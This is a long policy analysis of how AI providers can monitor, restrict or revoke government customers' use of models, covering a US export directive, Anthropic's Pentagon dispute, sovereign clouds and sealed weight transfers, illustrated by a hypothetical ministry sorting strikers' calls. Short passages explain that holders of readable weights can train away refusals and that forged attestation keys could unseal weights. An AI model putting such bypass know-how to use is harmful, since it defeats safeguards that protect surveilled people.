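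Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that companies and public bodies in allied states had no notice of the shutdown and no claim under their contracts. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access. This is a reasonable request from a hospital system or a cyber defence agency. However, a guarantee that covered every ministry would protect the interception unit as firmly as the Nimbus contract protects Israel's military. The guarantee would need an exception for abuse that someone other than the recipient could invoke.

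A future order could shut out one country and leave the rest connected. HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. A provider could use that data to carry out such an order. A selective order would do less damage, so it would be easier to issue.

### Whether remote access is an export

The Commerce Department's authority to issue the directive is in doubt, so it is also uncertain whether a home government could use the same route against an abusive ministry. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what companies may send abroad, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can write privately to a single company to require a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The bureau has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.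 Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Under the regulations, a company exports a controlled item when it sends the item out of the country, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. In the letter, the department claimed that access to the models counted as both.

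The case against this reading starts with the fact that a person who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back an answer and never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The rule on deemed exports also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

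The government's best reply is probably that enough access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because someone can ask it an enormous number of questions and train a new model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. But reverse engineering poses the same kind of risk for object code, and the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

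Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some individual answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify. This theory would support an order against particular outputs, but the June letter named the two models and barred all foreign access to them. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks a blanket ban would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were failing, which was in dispute.

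The letter has other weaknesses. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the licence requirement to citizens of every country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. House members evidently doubted that existing law already did so, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

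A summary of a striker's phone call is not information needed to build a weapon, so the theory about individual answers would not cover the interior ministry's use. The department would have to argue more broadly that all remote use is an export. If courts rejected that argument, even putting the ministry on the Entity List would not automatically end its API access, because the list restricts exports. The law is clearer for weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export controls. The government could refuse to license their delivery to the ministry. After delivery, revoking the licence would make further support illegal, but the ministry's copy would keep running.

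No court appears to have settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the directive and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Its complaint claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export control and emergency powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week after the filing, which left little for an injunction to block, and no ruling seems to have followed. The bureau's November interim rule on remote access concerns who may use advanced chips in data centres and does not settle whether asking a hosted model a question counts as an export.

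### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the June letter arrived, Anthropic was already in court against another part of the same government over a limit it could write into a contract but not enforce technically. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

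The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic could do about a breach. Once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Although Claude Gov ran in the cloud, in these three respects Anthropic was in the same position as a company that had installed its software on the customer's premises. A safeguard in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

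In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

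Anthropic refused. On the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Both men still expected the service to continue for up to six months during the changeover, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful. The government was claiming a right to leave at once that it denied to Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department that day.

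A departmental memo justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. The government later backed away from this argument in court because it had no evidence that Anthropic could do so; the company's only means of control was a clause in a contract.

The government's position has a stronger basis than that memo. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This has some support in the record, where the department's chief negotiator says Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officials call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, commanders might have needed a company's permission in the middle of an operation. But a limit agreed before delivery is much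 less intrusive, and a department that dislikes such a limit can buy from someone else. The district court accepted that the department was free to choose its vendor, but ruled on 27 August that the government had gone much further by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism and denying the company due process.

The ruling left a second designation in place, because the department had designated Anthropic under two statutes. In September the department told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions and that the August decision did not help Anthropic with the second, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States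 Department of War*, the majority concluded that the defence secretary had stayed within his powers under the supply chain law and the Constitution, since weighing the risks of new technology was his job.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic remains excluded under the second statute. Other providers can see that Anthropic lost a government's business and spent months in litigation because it wrote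 two limits into a contract.

### Licences that the provider cannot take back

The US government has also tried to settle this question in its standard contracts. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that draft terms from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, would require AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose. HSF Kramer describes the proposed terms as giving the government free rein over every AI tool it buys. The terms were still a proposal in late June.

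A software licence is a permission, and a supplier can usually end it if the customer breaks the conditions. If the licence is irrevocable, the supplier can generally sue for money but can't withdraw the permission. If the ministry holds the weights, an irrevocable licence therefore removes the provider's last legal ground for telling it to stop. If the provider hosts the model, the customer also needs the provider to keep its servers running. A buyer who wants the same protection for a hosted model must also have the contract require the provider to continue the service, which is roughly what the Israeli officials did.

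Such terms are easier to justify for an army than for a police force. A military that has built a model into its air defences could lose lives if the supplier withdrew in a dispute over fees. A police interception unit that lost its model would go back to having analysts read the transcripts. A contract could therefore forbid sudden suspension only for systems that protect life. Neither the Nimbus clause, as the reporters describe it, nor the American "any lawful use" demand makes this distinction.

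The American terms also weaken the US government's bargaining position abroad. If a US official urged a provider to keep the right to suspend service to a foreign interior ministry, the ministry's negotiators would surely point out that the US government refuses to sign such a clause itself.

### What a foreign ministry can threaten instead

A foreign interior ministry cannot invoke the Defense Production Act or bar American defence contractors from dealing with the provider. Its best chance to protect its access comes before it signs, while several providers are competing and it can make a ban on suspension a condition of the tender. Israel did this, and its contract was large enough that two of the world's richest companies accepted the condition.

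A small country has less to offer a provider. The organised-crime unit's 24 million tokens a day would cost $120 at $5 per million, or about $44,000 a year. A provider would hardly notice losing that, but it would worry about losing the rest of the government's business, especially if the ministry could persuade the tax office, the health service and the state bank to leave too. A contract for the whole state therefore protects its worst agency from being cut off better than a separate contract would.

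After signing, the ministry can go to its own courts, as Nayara Energy did in Delhi when Microsoft cut off its email. It can also put pressure on the provider's local employees. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian app stores, after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia. Such pressure works on a hosted service too, since a provider with all its servers abroad may still have a sales office in the capital. A provider with no staff in the country is harder to coerce, but also less likely to learn what the ministry is doing.

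Wealthy governments can buy stakes in AI providers, which might make a provider more reluctant to suspend service to their agencies. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. There is no public evidence that MGX has influenced how OpenAI treats government customers, and a minority stake gives it no formal control over such decisions.

The ministry's government can also appeal directly to the provider's government. Saudi Arabia regained use of spyware from the Israeli company NSO after the crown prince called Israel's prime minister. An ally that can offer military bases or oil can make a similar call to Washington. This may be the most effective form of pressure, because the provider's government is the only party that can both forbid a service and protect it.

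### Agreements that add rights

Some deals try to give the provider or its home government more rights than an ordinary contract would. The best-known is the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, which includes a quarterly compliance committee and arbitration in London. When they announced their partnership, the companies promised to comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity.

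End use matters here because of G42's past. The New York Times reported in 2019, citing US officials, that the Emirati government used a messaging app called ToTok to spy on its users. The Associated Press then found that G42 was the sole registered shareholder of the company behind the app. One of ToTok's creators denied that it was a spying tool.

The public descriptions of the agreement concentrate on keeping technology away from China. Microsoft's president told Reuters in 2024 about rules for verifying customers' identities, and G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. An identity check shows that a customer is the Emirati police rather than a Chinese laboratory, but not whose calls the police are sorting. Microsoft's ordinary terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so they may protect the population more than the special agreement does, as long as no other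 contract overrides them. Because Microsoft operates the cloud in G42's data centre, it would also have the technical ability to act on a breach.

The arrangements between the United States and the Emirates follow the same priorities. In May 2025 the two governments announced a partnership on AI and plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and where American companies would run the computing. The White House said that the Emirates had committed to align its national security regulations with those of the United States, including protections against the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia processors, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Neither that announcement nor the department's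 announcement of the agreement with Qatar a year later included a condition on surveillance.

These deals give the home government leverage because it releases the chips in stages and can refuse the next shipment without needing a legal theory about remote access. That leverage is strongest while the recipient is still building, and it shrinks as the recipient gets the capacity it wanted, since installed processors keep working. An organised-crime unit needs about one server to sort its calls, so withholding tens of thousands of processors would hurt the recipient government's AI ambitions but hardly affect the unit. The threat could still work if the head of government cared more about the data centres than about the strike committee.

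Very little is public about enforcement. Microsoft and G42 have not announced any breach, penalty or suspension under their agreement. G42 might have complied, the committee might have looked only at chips and security, or the parties might have settled problems quietly. Arbitration is generally confidential under English law, so outsiders might not learn of a case even if Microsoft won one.

Under an agreement like this, the interior ministry could add the demonstrations category the day after a committee meeting. The model would then sort about 54,000 of the strike committee's calls in the three months before the next meeting. At that meeting, members would still need a reason to ask about categories. If they did ask, and the provider went to arbitration, its opponent would be the local company that signed the agreement, not the police unit.

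## Sovereign clouds: what local hosting takes from the provider

Microsoft operates the cloud inside G42's data centre, so it could act on a breach there. But governments that shop for a "sovereign cloud" usually want one that a foreign company can neither search nor switch off. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, found that American companies sell several different things under that name. Sometimes the provider keeps running the cloud and adds local rules, sometimes a local company runs the provider's software, and sometimes local staff run everything at a site with no link to the provider. An interior ministry that sorts intercepted calls could buy any of these, and its choice would determine what the provider could do if the ministry added a category for people planning demonstrations.

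### A region that the provider runs under local rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, keeps it separate from its other data centres, and lets only staff who live in the European Union operate it. According to Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026), AWS planned an exercise for 24 October to cut this cloud off from its global network.

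AWS staff still hold the administrator accounts, keep the logs and install the updates, and customers renew their contracts with AWS. AWS therefore has nearly all the powers of an ordinary host against an abusive ministry. But local staff now have to pass any warning about a customer to headquarters, and that was the weak point in Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

Microsoft has mostly kept its ordinary European data centres and limited what its own staff can do in them. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tools Microsoft announced on 20 October. With Data Guardian, a European partner oversees Microsoft engineers' remote logins to customers' systems. The Production Touch Ledger records those logins so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Such a record usually adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry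 before it. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later code, and a customer who has kept a copy of the latest code will notice. Frontier Research points out that Microsoft is introducing both tools in phases and they don't yet cover every service.

These tools give customers more information about Microsoft's staff without giving Microsoft any more about its customers. A support technician who might have noticed the demonstrations category now logs in under observation and has good reason to look at as little as possible.

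Customers can also keep their root key in their own hardware or leave it with a trusted third party, as Singal (2026) reported in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*. A cloud typically encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts those keys with a single root key. If the root key is in the ministry's device, Microsoft's storage service needs that device to decrypt a file's key. Once the ministry refuses, nobody at Microsoft can read the archive, and a court that orders Microsoft to hand it over will get only encrypted data. If Unit 8200 had held such a key, a European regulator that seized its recordings could not have listened to them. The unit could also have made every copy useless as evidence by destroying the key.

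Microsoft still runs the model, so it can continue to block requests and close accounts. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an implicit admission that local controls leave both companies subject to American law. The promise covers only government orders, so a provider can still cut off a police unit for breaking its terms of service.

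### A local company that runs the provider's software

In France, the consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms company Orange set up Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software. S3NS, majority-owned by the defence company Thales, runs Google's. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, offers Microsoft's technology to the German public sector.

The local company administers the cloud, keeps the logs and decides when to install Microsoft's updates. The two companies handle renewals between themselves, so no ministry has a direct licence that Microsoft could let lapse.

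Microsoft can probably see how much capacity Bleu uses in total, but not which agency uses it or for what. If a French police unit abuses the service, Microsoft cannot close the unit's account. It can only threaten to stop supplying Bleu altogether, which would harm every hospital and tax office on the same cloud. Microsoft weakened this threat in April 2025, when it announced that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary.

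The powers that the provider gives up pass to the local company. Bleu can read usage records, enforce its own terms and close an account. It is also subject to the law of the state it serves, which may be its largest customer. A French company might well refuse an illegal request from the French police, since it could defend the refusal in court. A local company in a country without independent courts would have little protection if it refused.

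### Installations with no connection

Microsoft released a disconnected version of Azure Local, its cloud software for customers' own data centres, in February 2026. The steps in Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* show how little the company learns about the user:

1. The customer asks Microsoft to approve its account for disconnected use.
2. It chooses between limited connectivity and a full air gap, and states how many processor cores it plans to run.
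3. It takes a two-month trial or an annual term, which it pays for monthly.
4. It downloads a licence file of less than a kilobyte and more than 250 gigabytes of software, and carries them to the site on portable media.
5. From then on, its own staff carry updates in and, if they want help, error logs out.

Microsoft keeps a billing record in one of its ordinary regions but receives no data from the installation. The approval in the first step is the company's best opportunity to refuse an abusive agency, though it serves another purpose. Gaynor (2026) notes in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local* that customers must justify a business need to disconnect. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, found that the company doesn't define that need and may simply want to discourage customers from disconnecting, since a connection makes billing easier. An interior ministry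 with secret wiretaps could easily justify an isolated system.

Google sells a similar product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which it describes in the datasheet as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The listed features would suit the interception unit very well. They include speech recognition in 13 languages, with telephone calls as one suggested source, and text translation in 105. Customers manage their own encryption keys and choose how long to keep logs.

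Google's contract terms apply its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI to these isolated systems too. Under the terms specific to this product, Google may also suspend AI services immediately if, among other grounds, it suspects the customer of copying a model, building a competing one or serving children, or if the customer fails to guard the models properly. Surveillance isn't among the listed grounds, although the main agreement may allow suspension for breaking the use policy. Google would need someone inside the building to carry out a suspension. If a ministry chose the version that Google's own staff operate, Google would have administrators in the server room, even without a network connection.

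A newer feature, which Microsoft (2026) announced in preview on 17 November, lets a customer move a connected Azure Local installation to local management without reinstalling anything or interrupting running programs. This is useful for oil rigs and armies, but a police unit could also use it to avoid scrutiny after press reports about its conduct. Microsoft could refuse to approve disconnected use, but only if it suspected misuse before the unit made the switch.

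| | Provider's region with local rules | Local company with the provider's software | Disconnected installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Microsoft's European regions | Bleu, S3NS, Delos Cloud | Azure Local disconnected, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped |
| Monitor | Usage and accounts; content unless the contract or encryption prevents it | Total capacity, for billing | Size of the order and the buyer's name |
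| Restrict | One request, feature or account | Only through the local company | Only what the provider built in before delivery |
| Revoke | Within hours | By ending supply to the whole cloud | By refusing the next update or renewal |

### Which models and safeguards come with each form

The strongest closed models are easiest to get where the provider still runs the machines. Microsoft keeps AI processing for European customers inside the EU and has extended in-country processing for its Copilot assistant to 15 countries. OpenAI lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally, and its OpenAI for Countries initiative plans data centres abroad that will run its models. The first large foreign partner was the United Arab Emirates, which the American organisation Freedom House rates "not free". According to Meinhardt and colleagues, OpenAI defends such partnerships by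 arguing that they can make governments more liberal. That claim would take years to test. OpenAI keeps its models closed in these deals, so it gives up less control than Google or Microsoft does when selling a disconnected system.

Google went further than its rivals by putting its own leading models on customers' premises. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro for Google Distributed Cloud, with an air-gapped version ready and a connected one in preview. SC Media lists three Singaporean government bodies among the early users. One of them, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, develops technology for the police and other services under the Ministry of Home Affairs, so an interior ministry's agency already has a leading model on site. Google hasn't published what the agency does with it.

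The connected version runs on hardware that Google manages inside the customer's building. The chips use confidential computing, which prevents Google from reading a ministry's prompts and transcripts and also prevents the ministry from reading Gemini's weights.

Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry Local, became generally available for Azure Local in November. Microsoft promises a growing catalogue of models and lets customers bring their own, but its announcement doesn't commit to including OpenAI's strongest models. InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) reports that the service for building AI agents is still in preview and that support for Nvidia's larger B300 servers has no date. None of these limits would delay the interception unit, which can sort transcripts with a modest model.

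The safeguards move with the models, but the customer sees the warnings instead of the provider. Google's on-site version filters harmful content automatically and keeps audit logs, which the customer reads. Microsoft is previewing a feature that lets Foundry Local customers apply "the guardrail model of their choice". A bank might choose one that catches leaked account numbers. An interior ministry could choose one that only blocks swearing and still truthfully tell its parliament that the system has a safeguard.

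### The laws that shaped these products

Much of the demand for these designs comes from European worries about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that a company under American jurisdiction possesses or controls, wherever the company stores it. They normally need a warrant for the content of messages, and the Act doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt what they hold. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

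The French answer is SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the national cybersecurity agency grants to cloud services. A qualified company must have its seat in the European Union and store and administer customers' data there. A single shareholder from outside the Union may hold at most 24 per cent of the company, and all such shareholders together at most 39 per cent. Microsoft and Google can't meet those limits with their own subsidiaries, which largely explains why Bleu and S3NS exist. The AWS cloud would fail the ownership test, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge its protection from foreign legal demands narrower than a locally owned cloud's. A purely French company has the simplest route, and OVHcloud obtained the qualification for its public cloud in September 2026.

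The European Commission grades clouds by degree of sovereignty. Frontier Research reports that the Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in June, has 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, operations, supply chain and AI. An earlier version, used in an October 2025 tender, had levels from 0 to 4. At level 0, companies outside the EU control the service. At level 2, called "data sovereignty", European law applies and courts can enforce it, but the service still depends heavily on foreign suppliers. Level 4 requires European control with no critical foreign dependence. Azure with a customer-held key could plausibly reach the middle of that scale, but no cloud built on American software could reach the top.

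The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which had not been adopted as of late October. An analyst quoted by Singal says it would limit the use of American clouds for sensitive government data in many areas. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that the State Department told diplomats to lobby against such rules on the grounds that they would hold back American AI.

LeMagIT's *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* (2026) argues that running Azure offline improves resilience but leaves the question of American law open, and that Bleu remains the only sovereign choice in Microsoft's range. The argument seems too strong for data, because Microsoft can't hand over what it doesn't have, but it is right about everything the customer still needs from Microsoft, since sanctions or an export order could stop the next update.

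These rules all concern what foreigners might do to a customer's data or service, not what a government customer does to its own population. European legislators can leave that to data protection authorities, national courts and the European Court of Human Rights, but governments elsewhere can buy the same products without being subject to those institutions.

### The same installation in two countries

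The features that stop a foreign spy from reading a system's data, or a hostile president from shutting it off, also stop a supplier who objects to repression from intervening. Suppose two interior ministries buy identical disconnected installations, each with an open-weight model, on-site speech recognition, and a root key kept in a safe in the ministry. Foreign agencies cannot read either ministry's wiretaps, and a sanctions dispute cannot halt a kidnapping inquiry overnight. After a year, an official in each ministry adds a category for people planning demonstrations, and the supplier can neither see the change nor block it.

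In the first country, the courts regularly rule against the government. Police arrest a member of the strike committee, and her lawyer asks how they knew about a private meeting. The judge orders the ministry to produce its audit logs. An inspector can enter the server room, and a technician who deletes records risks prison. Local hosting helps the judge here, because if an American company had held the logs, she might have needed its cooperation or that of a foreign court.

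In the second country, the judge doesn't ask. The ministry has set its logs to delete themselves after a day, and no law forbids it. Microsoft or Google knows little beyond the size of the ministry's order. Journalists may not know the system exists, because many air-gapped installations are classified, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Microsoft at least had invoices, emails and account records to search after newspapers reported on Unit 8200.

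Providers cannot count on a country staying in one of these groups. Poland was a member of the European Union with a functioning court system when its agencies used the spyware Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to figures that its justice minister gave parliament after a change of government. Judges approved much of the surveillance, and some later said that nobody had told them which tool the agencies would use. A government can also buy cloud software in good faith and then lose the next election to a party that uses it differently, and the contract may outlast both governments.

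A technical fix would need to distinguish a lawful refusal from an abusive one, but a locked key store records only that someone refused. Splitting the root key between the ministry and the constitutional court might help a little. The ministry could not then unlock the system alone, though it could still make the archive unreadable by destroying its half. This would check the ministry's power in the first country but not in the second, where the court would hand over its half on request. The provider could hold the other half instead of the court, but then a foreign company could switch the system off, and the ministry would lose the independence it was buying.

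That leaves the provider only the choice of whom to sell to. It could offer the disconnected version only where independent courts oversee wiretaps, and sell other countries a hosted service. Microsoft already has an approval procedure in which it could ask about court oversight. But a ministry that was refused could try other sellers, and a provider that publicly rated its customers' courts would face diplomatic complaints.

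### How long a disconnected system lasts

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American offers "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence, because governments still rely on the same few companies for chips, software and models. Stanford's institute has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. The funding is unlikely to explain a conclusion that undercuts those companies' advertising. A more serious limitation is that the survey relies mainly on public announcements. It shows what customers still need from the providers, but not how soon losing it would affect them.

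This matters for abuse because a provider can withhold whatever a customer still needs. Suppose the second ministry installs the newest release on 1 January and its provider then refuses all further contact. Under the providers' written terms, the system would soon be out of date. Microsoft requires Azure Local customers to stay within six months of the latest release to keep their support, so the ministry would lose support by July. Google tells customers who operate the system themselves to install each release within 30 days of notice. Its *Software support and deprecation policy* allows 60 days, with an outer limit of 120, but forbids skipping feature or minor versions and limits support for each minor version to a year from publication. When the subscription ends, customers must stop using the software and delete it.

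An unsupported system keeps running, however, and a ministry that sorts strikers' calls may not worry much about deletion clauses. Programs stop mainly when something inside them expires. The parts of a cloud system identify themselves to each other with certificates, which are digital credentials with an end date. Microsoft warns that customers must update Azure Local at least once a year to keep one set of certificates valid and virtual machine management working. In its July release for a portable version of its air-gapped system, Google (2026) added a way to renew the certificates that virtual machines check at start-up. A ministry that never received such a release might be unable to restart some of its virtual machines after a power cut.

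Licences expire too. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?* (Ghosh, 2024), a thread on Microsoft's forum, a Microsoft employee said that each offline copy of the company's packaged AI services, which include speech recognition, runs on a licence file with an end date. The employee said a trial licence lasts three months, after which the customer needs an annual one. The ministry's transcription could therefore stop while its language model kept working. It is less clear whether Azure Local itself would stop. Hardware makers sell a version of Microsoft's basic licence that needs no annual renewal. The disconnected management software does have an annual term, but Microsoft doesn't state in its instructions whether running machines stop when it ends.

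Setting the clocks back might make expired certificates and licences work again, but it would put a false date on every recording and log entry. Prosecutors in the first country could hardly use such recordings in court, while the second ministry could keep a separate record of the real dates.

Security flaws would also accumulate, but they threaten an isolated system less than a connected one, since an attacker has to get into the building or smuggle in a memory stick. The size of the installation is a more effective limit. Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t* argued in March 2026 that large installations can't be truly disconnected. Microsoft has since improved the product, but any limit that remains would hinder an archive of a whole population's calls, though not the few servers that a police unit needs.

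A closed model in a sealed installation would probably keep working for a year or two after the provider withdraws, and somewhat longer with resourceful technicians. An open-weight model from Foundry Local's catalogue has no such limit, because the ministry could copy it to an ordinary server before the certificates expired and lose only the software that managed it.

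## Transfer of model weights: what control remains

A ministry can copy an open-weight model to an ordinary server because it can read the weights. A provider that delivers a closed model on-premise must decide whether to let the ministry read the weights.

A delivery consists mostly of files. The largest hold the weights, and smaller ones describe the model's structure and how to turn text into tokens. Serving software loads the weights onto accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips that run AI models) and answers many requests at once. Some contracts add training tools, which let the recipient adjust the model to its own data. For the interior ministry that sorts intercepted calls, these tools could matter more than the model, since a year's work gives it 14.6 million labelled transcripts to train on.

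The transfer is hard to reverse because weights are easy to copy. The French company Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Mistral. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte a second. A provider that ends a licence can demand a signed certificate of deletion, but no inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy. Anyone who holds readable weights can also remove a model's trained refusals with further training.

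### Ordinary transfer and transfer to a supervised operator

In an ordinary transfer, the recipient gets readable weights and can run them in any way the contract allows. Some US agencies can now buy this from American companies. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that puts NVIDIA's open models on isolated government systems. The agencies can train the models on their own data, and they own the results, including the weights. If the interior ministry bought the same arrangement, the contract would be the provider's only means of control. The provider could sue over the category for people planning demonstrations, but only if it learned that the category existed.

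A provider can instead license the weights to a supervised operator, such as a local data-centre company, which gives the ministry only an account. The licence can require the operator to keep logs, admit auditors and use vetted staff. Someone outside the police then holds the administrator accounts, and an audit that samples the instructions sent to the model might reveal the new category.

An operator also has more to lose than a police unit, because it has lenders, other customers and perhaps property abroad that a court could seize. It would probably stop running the model if the provider ended the licence, unless the interior ministry intervened. But the operator's staff can read the weights, so an official who wanted a copy would need to persuade only one of them.

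### Sealed weights

Sealed delivery puts the weights on the recipient's machines in a form that the recipient cannot read. It uses confidential computing and the same remote attestation that lets a customer check a hosted service, but here the provider checks the customer's machine. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a design for it, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence. In the ministry's case it would go roughly like this:

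1. The provider encrypts the weights and signs a package containing the software that will run them. It also writes the conditions under which a key service may release the decryption key.
2. The provider sends the encrypted files to the ministry. Copies are useless without the key.
3. The ministry's server starts a sealed virtual machine from the provider's package.
4. The sealed machine asks the key service for the key and sends its signed attestation report, which the service compares with the values the provider approved.
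5. If everything matches, the service sends the key through an encrypted channel. The weights become readable only in protected memory, and the model starts taking requests.
6. When the key expires, the machine has to pass the check again to get a new one.

According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, disabling a model's key stops the model only at its next start. To enforce a time limit, the provider has to put an end date on the key, which Microsoft's key service allows, and write the sealed software to shut down on that date.

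The length of the licence determines how many of the strike committee's calls the model sorts after the provider refuses renewal. The committee's members make 600 calls a day. If the provider refuses at a random point in a 30-day licence, the model sorts another 9,000 calls on average before the licence expires, compared with about 109,000 under a twelve-month licence and 300 under daily renewal. But with daily renewal, a network fault lasting more than a day also stops the model's work on the kidnapping cases.

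The provider also regains some power to restrict how the model is used. It can put a classifier inside the sealed package, and the ministry can't remove it because the altered package would fail the check. The provider can also withdraw approval from an old version to force the ministry to install a stricter one, which it can't do after an ordinary transfer.

The published design hardly improves monitoring because, as NVIDIA describes it, the provider does not see the model's inputs or outputs. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists what the key service records, including the machine's identity, the software version and the time of each key request. From these records the provider could work out how many machines the ministry runs and when they restart, but not whose calls the machines sort. The provider could get more information by making each key renewal depend on receiving a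 daily count from the classifier, if the ministry agreed to that before the sale.

| | Ordinary transfer | Licence to a supervised operator | Sealed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | Recipient | Operator | Nobody outside the provider, if the seal holds |
| Monitoring | None, unless the recipient reports | Audits and the operator's logs | Number of machines and restarts |
| Restriction | Trained refusals, which the recipient can remove | Operator can block uses | Classifier inside the seal |
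| Revocation | None | Operator stops, if it obeys | Key refused at the next restart or renewal |

### What the seal assumes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not protect against physical attack or against side channels, such as timing or power use, that can leak a secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that designers of this hardware have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack. That is reasonable in a commercial cloud, where the cloud company guards the building. After a sealed transfer, however, the ministry guards the building, so the party the seal is meant to keep out has physical access to the hardware.

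In October 2025 academic researchers showed that this risk is practical by publishing TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that recent Intel server processors use to sign their reports. Someone with such a key could forge the report in step 4, receive the model's key on an unsealed machine and copy the weights. After one success, that version of the model would permanently be no better protected than if it had been delivered unsealed. An intelligence service might go to that trouble for a model that finds software flaws, but a police unit that only sorts transcripts probably wouldn't, since it could download a good enough model.

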